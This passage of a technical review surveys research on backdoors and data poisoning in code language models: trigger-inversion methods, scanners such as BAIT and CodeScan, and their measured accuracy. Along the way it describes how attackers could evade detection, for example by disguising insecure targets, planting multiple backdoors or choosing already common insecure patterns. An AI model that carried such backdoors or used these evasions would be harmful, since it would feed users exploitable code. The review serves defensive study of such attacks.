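| 3 | 86.49% |
| 5 | 92.59% |
| 7 | 95.00% |

The paper's introduction gives 86.09% for three instructions, but the individual results average 86.49%. Three of the 15 models read raw bytes. For those, Zhang and colleagues inserted bytes that the program never executes, without using the dictionary or the solver. The average for three instructions over the other 12 models is 83.6%. On seven of these 12, PELICAN averaged 84%, while a token search adapted from text and limited to legal instructions averaged 43%. The inversion took about 30 minutes per model.

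This comparison is good evidence that searching over valid units works better than searching over tokens and enforcing validity afterwards. The method is harder to apply to source code. Zhang and colleagues chose it because the rules of assembly apply mostly within a single instruction, unlike those of languages such as Java. A source statement usually refers to variables declared elsewhere, so a dictionary of statements would need placeholders for each program's variable names. A style trigger changes the form of existing statements, which a dictionary of insertions can't represent.

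A defender could leave out the constraint solver, the most complicated part of PELICAN, because unlearning doesn't need programs that run correctly. But a wider search also finds more triggers that occur naturally. All 15 models were clean, yet three instructions changed 68% to nearly 100% of their correct predictions. These rates count any wrong answer as a success, which is easier than forcing one chosen label, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates for planted names. They still suggest that a search over larger units would need a stricter threshold, calibrated on clean models to avoid flagging them as backdoored.

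### Searching over program graphs

Another proposal is to search over program graphs, which represent statements and variables as nodes. Their edges show which statement can run after another and where each value comes from. A search could edit the graph, for example by replacing a loop node with an equivalent one, and then convert the result back to code. If every permitted edit preserves the program's meaning, the search produces only valid programs. One edit can also change many tokens at once.

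Choosing among the edits is difficult because CodeBERT and similar models read a sequence of tokens, and a step that turns a graph into text gives no gradient with respect to the graph. The defender would have to measure the loss of each edited program, whereas EliBadCode does this only for a shortlist of final candidates. This could work for a few hundred possible edits but would become slow for combinations of several. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested a graph search, so there is no evidence yet that it would recover a planted trigger.

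### Whether attackers would use these triggers

Sun and colleagues justify their narrower search by arguing that a careful attacker would avoid dead code, very long names and several backdoors in one model. If they are right, the most important case is a short name with a single target.

The argument is convincing for dead code. Ye and colleagues asked 20 people with computer science backgrounds, in two groups of ten, to find poisoned programs. One group found 92% of the programs with dead code, and the other found all of them. A defender can also remove unreachable branches and unused variables from every program before passing it to the model, without knowing the trigger.

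The evidence is weaker for style triggers. The same groups found 42% and 50% of them, the lowest rates in the study, compared with 50% and 67% for appended name pieces. These rates fit a test with 12 poisoned programs per trigger type, which would make the difference only one or two programs. The automated methods showed a clearer difference, finding less than half as many style triggers as name triggers. Style triggers were therefore at least as well hidden as names in these tests. The idea was not entirely new when EliBadCode appeared, since researchers had used style patterns to watermark code datasets in 2023.

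How well a name trigger evades detection also depends on the test. Spectral signature found almost none of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned samples in the original paper, but 81.68% of them on CodeT5 and 43.59% on StarCoder in tests by Ye and colleagues. The two papers used different tasks, models and amounts of poisoned data, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say which attack is the stealthiest.

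The assumption of a single backdoor has less support, since Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on multi-target backdoors in pre-trained code models. An attacker who publishes a finished model also has little reason to use only one backdoor or to avoid long names, because users never see the training data. Such an attacker only has to hide the triggered program at the moment of attack, and a reviewer who reads it is much more likely to object to an unreachable branch than to `i = i + 1`.

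## Trigger recovery in models that generate code

A defect detector has only two possible answers, so a defender can run one search for each. A model that completes programs has no fixed set of answers to search through. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Flask, a Python framework for building websites. When a programmer needs a line that displays a page, a clean model suggests `render_template()`, which has protections against malicious user input. A backdoored model does the same on ordinary prompts, but when the trigger is present it suggests `jinja2.Template().render()`. This also displays the page, but it lets an attacker inject scripts into it, a weakness called cross-site scripting. Both versions are valid Python and fit the context. The attacker's target is the insecure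 code, where in a classifier it would be a label.

### Two unknowns in one search

The defender now has to find a trigger $t$ and target code $y = (y_1,\dots,y_n)$ that together minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(t,y) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x\oplus t)\right]$$

where $x$ is a clean prompt and $p$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ after the prompt with the trigger. Yan and colleagues let their models write up to 60 tokens. With a vocabulary the size of CodeBERT's, that allows about $10^{282}$ targets, so a separate search for each is impossible. EliBadCode's joint search for code search was feasible because the target there was usually a single word.

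A search that can choose its own target output can reach a low loss even if the model has no backdoor. For example, nearly every code model writes `'February'` after `month = ['January',`, whatever name the defender has inserted elsewhere.

The trigger and the target also depend on each other. According to Yan and colleagues, who cite earlier work on general language models, the loss oscillates severely when a search optimises both. These invented losses show one way this can happen:

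| | True target | Other target |
|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Other trigger | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose the search has the true trigger and the wrong target, with a loss of 5.0. Changing only the target would lower the loss to 0.1, and changing only the trigger would lower it to 2.0. If the search makes both changes at once, it ends up with the wrong trigger and the true target, where the loss is 5.0 again, and the next step reverses both changes. Changing one at a time avoids this loop, but the search may then stop at a loss of 2.0, where the trigger and target are both wrong and changing either one alone would not lower the loss.

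Yan and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods on 20 poisoned code generators: GCG (the search algorithm that EliBadCode borrows), DBS, and PEZ, which optimises a prompt's embeddings and maps them to real tokens. None recovered the attacker's target from any model, and the code they returned had BLEU scores of 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test covered only general algorithms and a 60-token target. EliBadCode adds a name filter and a choice of position to GCG, and nobody has reported running the whole method on code completion.

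### A large model used as a classifier

Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on StarCoder, a large code model, after planting CodePoisoner's trigger in it. They report that the method removed the backdoor and did much better than the three baselines. StarCoder was presumably choosing between labels, as CodeBERT did in the main tests, rather than generating code, because one of the baselines, DBS, works only on classifiers.

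When the list of labels is short, the defender has the same problem as before but with a larger network. The result is mild evidence that the method does not depend on the model being small, but it provides little evidence about whether the search could find a trigger that makes StarCoder write an insecure line.

### Choosing the target word in advance

Chen and colleagues studied a case between classification and free generation. They chose a swap beforehand, such as "open" to "close" in a summary, or `==` to `!=` in a repaired function, and searched only for a name that causes it. For a program $c$, a target word $k$ and a candidate name $t$, they minimise

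$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(k \mid y_{<i},\, c\oplus t)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the output before position $i$, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. If a model summarises a function as "open the project file", the loss should fall when the new name makes "close" more likely in place of "open". But the formula sums over every position, so a model that wrote "close" throughout would have the lowest loss. The search presumably uses only the position of the original word, but Chen and colleagues don't say so.

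Chen and colleagues ran the search on clean models, so the table shows how often a natural trigger can cause each swap, given as ASRs in per cent. They used the 1-billion-parameter version of StarCoder and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, both without further training.

| Swap | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | StarCoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open → close | 9.88 | 22.43 | 4.08 | 7.50 | 10.35 |
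| close → open | 1.25 | 7.14 | 0.98 | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| write → read | 8.33 | 10.04 | 4.25 | 7.60 | 7.76 |
| read → write | 3.75 | 13.57 | 5.23 | 2.58 | 5.98 |
| `true` → `false` | 8.06 | 5.97 | 3.85 | | |
| `false` → `true` | 9.07 | 3.76 | 2.46 | | |
| `!=` → `==` | 2.18 | 1.21 | 1.65 | | |
| `==` → `!=` | 4.07 | 1.50 | 1.21 | | |

Of the 32 rates, 28 are below 10%, and the highest is 22.43%. In one case, renaming `id` to `jupyter_eid` made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

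These low rates are encouraging for defenders, because a planted trigger that worked 90% of the time would stand out more clearly here than in defect detection, where natural triggers reached 74%. However, Chen and colleagues didn't plant any backdoors in their summarisation and repair models, so it is unknown whether the search would recover one.

Unlearning the natural triggers lowered the average ASR to 3.5% for summaries and 1.7% for repairs, with a small loss of quality. CodeT5's BLEU score for summaries fell from 20.3 to 19.0, and the share of repairs that exactly matched the correct one fell from 14.1% to 13.2%.

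The larger obstacle is search time. On CodeBERT, EliBadCode took between 3 hours 54 minutes and 5 hours 26 minutes per swap, compared with about 15 minutes per label in defect detection. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap. One likely reason is that a classifier gives its answer in one step, while a summary is generated token by token. Stopping after ten updates without improvement cut some searches to between 28 and 41 minutes but produced slightly weaker triggers.

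This is practical only if the defender already suspects a particular swap, because trying each of CodeBERT's 50,265 tokens as the target word, at five hours each, would take about 29 years on one machine.

### Recovering the target without the trigger

BAIT, a scanner for general language models published in 2025, avoids the joint search by ignoring the trigger. Several of its developers had also worked on DBS. It relies on the fact that a language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the target is a product:

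$$p(y \mid x\oplus t) = p(y_1 \mid x\oplus t)\prod_{j=2}^{n} p(y_j \mid x\oplus t,\, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Every triggered training sample contains the whole target, so the model learns to predict the first target token from the trigger and each later token from the ones before it. Once part of the target is present, it strongly predicts the rest, and the trigger matters much less. If a defender adds the first target token after a clean prompt, a backdoored model will often generate the rest without the trigger, so the defender has to guess only one token instead of sixty.

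As Yan and colleagues describe it, BAIT appends each vocabulary token in turn to a set of clean prompts. A short warm-up run drops tokens whose continuations vary too much from prompt to prompt. A longer run extends the others into complete sequences and gives each one a Q-Score, which is the average probability of each token given the correct tokens before it, averaged over the prompts:

$$Q(y) \approx \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} p(y_j \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})\right]$$

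A score near 1 means that the model writes the same continuation whatever the prompt. This is suspicious in ordinary language, where different prompts normally lead to different sentences. For the code tests, Yan and colleagues counted a score above 0.85 as a sign of a backdoor, a threshold they chose to suit BAIT.

Harmless code often scores highly because code contains many fixed idioms. When the appended token is `month`, a clean model may list the months in order after every prompt. BAIT flagged 19 of the 27 clean models in the tests as poisoned.

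Real targets can score too low because their details vary. In the Flask example, the insecure code starts with `with open('index.html') as f:`, but the model may write `order.html` or `unsubscribe.html` to suit the prompt. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.95 to each of five tokens in the line and 0.20 to each of two tokens in the file name. The average is 0.74, so BAIT would reject the line even though its structure is the same every time.

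To isolate this problem, Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token for each of 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters. It recovered the target in 36 (42.9%), stopped during the warm-up in 24, and returned the wrong code in the other 24. Some of the wrong answers came from models that wrote the first line of an insecure network connection and then turned the following lines into comments.

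The Q-Score didn't separate these outcomes well. One sequence that contained a complete target, a web request with security checks switched off, scored 0.719, while a harmless list of browser details scored 0.899. Yan and colleagues also tried asking a language model whether each high-scoring sequence was insecure. This removed all the false alarms on clean models, but the combined method found only 18 of the 84 poisoned models.

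### How CodeScan compares programs

Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, which they will present at the security conference CCS in November 2026, to look for repeated structure instead of repeated tokens. Like BAIT, it needs only the model's outputs. It works as follows:

1. Choose a class of weakness, such as cross-site scripting, and collect 20 clean prompts that end just before the place where the weakness could appear.
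2. Add one vocabulary token to the end of each prompt and let the model write up to 60 more tokens.
3. Remove comments and blank lines, then parse the first line of each output into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the grammatical structure of code. Replace variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, and group the outputs whose trees match.
4. If one or two groups dominate, keep them and repeat the comparison on the next line. Otherwise stop, and save the lines up to that point as a candidate.
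5. Rebuild one piece of code from each candidate, using the most common form of each argument.
6. Ask a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether this code contains the chosen weakness. If it does, report the model as poisoned. If not, go back to step 2 with the next token.

After step 3, `with open('index.html') as f:` and `with open('order.html') as page:` have the same tree, so the file name no longer hides the target. Step 5 restores details that the placeholders removed, because an argument can determine whether code is safe. For example, a web request is insecure if an option turns off certificate checks, and the rebuilt code contains that option if most of the outputs in the group do. Step 6 deals with the months, which are repetitive but harmless.

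Step 4 uses the entropy of the group sizes. If $p_i$ is the share of outputs in group $i$ and there are $K$ groups, then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\log_2 p_i, \qquad H_{\max} = \log_2 K$$

CodeScan keeps the largest group alone if it has more than five outputs and is at least twice the size of the second. If not, it compares $H$ with 85% of the maximum. These invented cases show the three possible decisions for 20 outputs:

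| Group sizes | Largest ÷ second | $H / H_{\max}$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 3, 2, 1 | 4.7 | not used | keep the largest |
| 9, 8, 1, 1, 1 | 1.1 | 0.73 | keep the two largest |
| 6, 5, 5, 4 | 1.2 | 0.99 | stop |

### How well CodeScan works

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 111 had 7 billion parameters and came from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families. The team had poisoned 84 of these 111 with four published attacks to make them generate code with cross-site scripting flaws, disabled certificate checks or network connections open to every interface. CodeScan's F1 scores for the three weaknesses were 0.97, 1.00 and 0.98. The other six models, all backdoored, had 14 to 34 billion parameters, and CodeScan detected each one in 7 to 54 minutes.

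The F1 scores cover only the poisoned models. CodeScan flagged all 84 of them and recovered the right kind of insecure code from 81. It also flagged 2 of the 27 clean models. Counting those two as errors lowers the F1 score only to 0.97, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 24%.

The defender also has to name the weakness in advance, so false alarms add up when scanning for several weaknesses. The reported rates seem to come from checking each clean model for just one. If a scan for one class of weakness wrongly flags 7.4% of clean models, and the errors are independent, scans for ten classes would wrongly flag 54% of them at least once.

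Scanning a clean model also takes longer than scanning a poisoned one. CodeScan stops at the first insecure pattern it finds, so the average scan of a poisoned model took 58 minutes. On a clean model it continues until it has tried the whole vocabulary or reached Yan and colleagues' six-hour limit. The limit may have ended some scans of clean models before they reached a token that would have caused a false alarm. Yan and colleagues note that the limit helps BAIT in this way, and the same applies to CodeScan.

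Most of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from the language model in step 6. Yan and colleagues also tried a version that skips the syntax trees and asks GPT-5 mini about the 20 raw outputs for every token. Its F1 scores were 0.91, 0.98 and 0.98, and it wrongly flagged three clean models, but it took about three times as long as CodeScan. Its measured accuracy is also inflated because, when time ran out, Yan and colleagues let it check the outputs for the attacker's true first token, which they did not do for CodeScan.

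GPT-5 mini looks reliable on the weaknesses that Yan and colleagues tested. When the prompt named the weakness, it detected 98% to 100% of 300 samples, half disguised to evade static analysis and half to evade GPT-4. All 300 samples were insecure, so the test doesn't measure how often it would flag safe code as insecure. An attacker can also use a newer model to write the disguise. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 write a six-line version of the cross-site scripting target, GPT-5 mini reported the wrong weakness, and GPT-5.6 Sol reported none, although it correctly identified what the code did. Because they had no strong enough checker, they gave CodeScan the true first token and inspected its output by hand. CodeScan had recovered the insecure pattern, but an unattended scan might have passed the backdoored model as clean.

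Two other attempts at evasion were less successful. In the first, Yan and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned data to as little as 0.2% of 80,000 training samples, and found no level at which the attack worked well but CodeScan's comparison failed. This test also started from the true first token. In the second attempt, one trigger led to three different insecure versions of the same code. CodeScan missed the third version but found the other two, which is enough to flag the model.

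A more direct countermeasure would be to weaken the link between the target's first token and its later tokens. In a variation on the SOS attack, an attacker could add clean samples in which `with` starts a secure version of the same function. Yan and colleagues did not test this. It might also weaken the backdoor, since the model would need the trigger to choose the later tokens as well as the first.

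### Poisoning without a trigger

Half of the 84 poisoned models had no trigger. In this kind of attack, the attacker pairs ordinary prompts with insecure code, and the surrounding context leads the model to produce that code. Anyone who asks such a model to finish a Flask function may get insecure code.

Trigger inversion fails on these models because the target is already likely without any inserted name. The method searches for a name that makes the target much more likely when the defender inserts it. Suppose a model writes the insecure line after 80% of suitable prompts. It might do so after 81% when a variable is renamed to `getValue`, and after 79% when it is renamed to `buf`. The search would return `getValue`, and training the model to ignore that name would not affect the attack.

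Scanning for the target still works because it does not depend on a trigger. Appending the first token also helps when the model seldom writes the insecure code unprompted, because it takes the model past the point where it would usually choose the safe version. In tests with little poisoned data, CodeScan's comparison recovered the target even though the attack rarely succeeded.

Trigger-free poisoning is harder to distinguish from bad habits that a model learned from ordinary code. For example, `s.bind("", 0)` opens a network connection on every interface, which exposes a service more widely than necessary. Tutorials use it often, and clean models wrote it so frequently that Yan and colleagues set the checker to ignore it. An attacker could exploit such an exception by choosing an insecure pattern that is already common. The risk to the person using the code is much the same whether the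 pattern came from an attacker or a tutorial.

CodeScan detects poisoning but does not repair the model, though its output could make repair easier. If there is no trigger, the defender could train the model further on secure versions of the recovered code. If there may be one, the defender could hold the recovered target fixed in the loss and search only for the trigger, as in the search for word swaps. Yan and colleagues did not try either approach.

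### Trigger recovery in general language models

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind CodePoisoner) presents BABI, a method that finds triggers without using gradients. BABI builds a phrase one token at a time. It first scores nearly every token in the vocabulary on its own and keeps the best 20. It then pairs each of these with every possible second token, in both orders, keeps the best 20 pairs, and repeats the process for a third token.

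The score has to exclude words that point to the target label for good reasons. "Magnificent" pushes a film review towards "positive", but that is ordinary language, not a backdoor. BABI minimises

$$L(z) = M(z) + \lambda K(z)$$

where $M(z)$ is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label after the candidate $z$ goes into the prompt. $K(z)$ measures how closely the model's internal representation of $z$ resembles its representations of clean samples with the target label. A word such as "magnificent" should resemble positive reviews, so it gets a penalty. A planted trigger should not resemble them.

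Li and colleagues tested this on ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, a text model, five of them poisoned with the phrase "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models, and the full phrase was among the top three candidates in two of them. A combination of success rate and confidence separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, but Li and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results.

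Li and colleagues did not test BABI on code. All ten of their models chose between "positive" and "negative", and they leave free-form answers to future work. The idea behind the penalty could still be useful for code, where `filename` has a legitimate connection with queries about files. The search would take a lot of computation, since with about 30,000 tokens the second round alone has roughly 1.2 million candidates, compared with the 6,400 that EliBadCode measures for each label. Like EliBadCode's search, it could also fail on a model trained to ignore incomplete triggers.

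### The tested models and the ones in use

The models in these experiments are well behind those that programmers use in late 2026. The largest that Chen and colleagues searched directly have just over 1 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues scanned bigger models, but these were CodeLlama, from 2023, and StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, from 2024. They left out the newer Qwen3-Coder because its smallest version has 30 billion parameters. The models they used to check the code, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.6, are two or three years newer than the models under test.

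Many programmers now use assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, which often run on hosted models. Outsiders can't compute gradients for a hosted model, so they can't run EliBadCode's search on it. CodeScan could in principle run on one, but with 20 prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need up to a million requests for each class of weakness. The service would also have to let the user write the first token of the model's answer, which a plain completion model allows but a chat assistant may not.

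Assistants can also read a whole repository, run commands and edit several files. Yan and colleagues suggest that CodeScan might extend to compromised agents and tools, but they tested it only on completing a single function.
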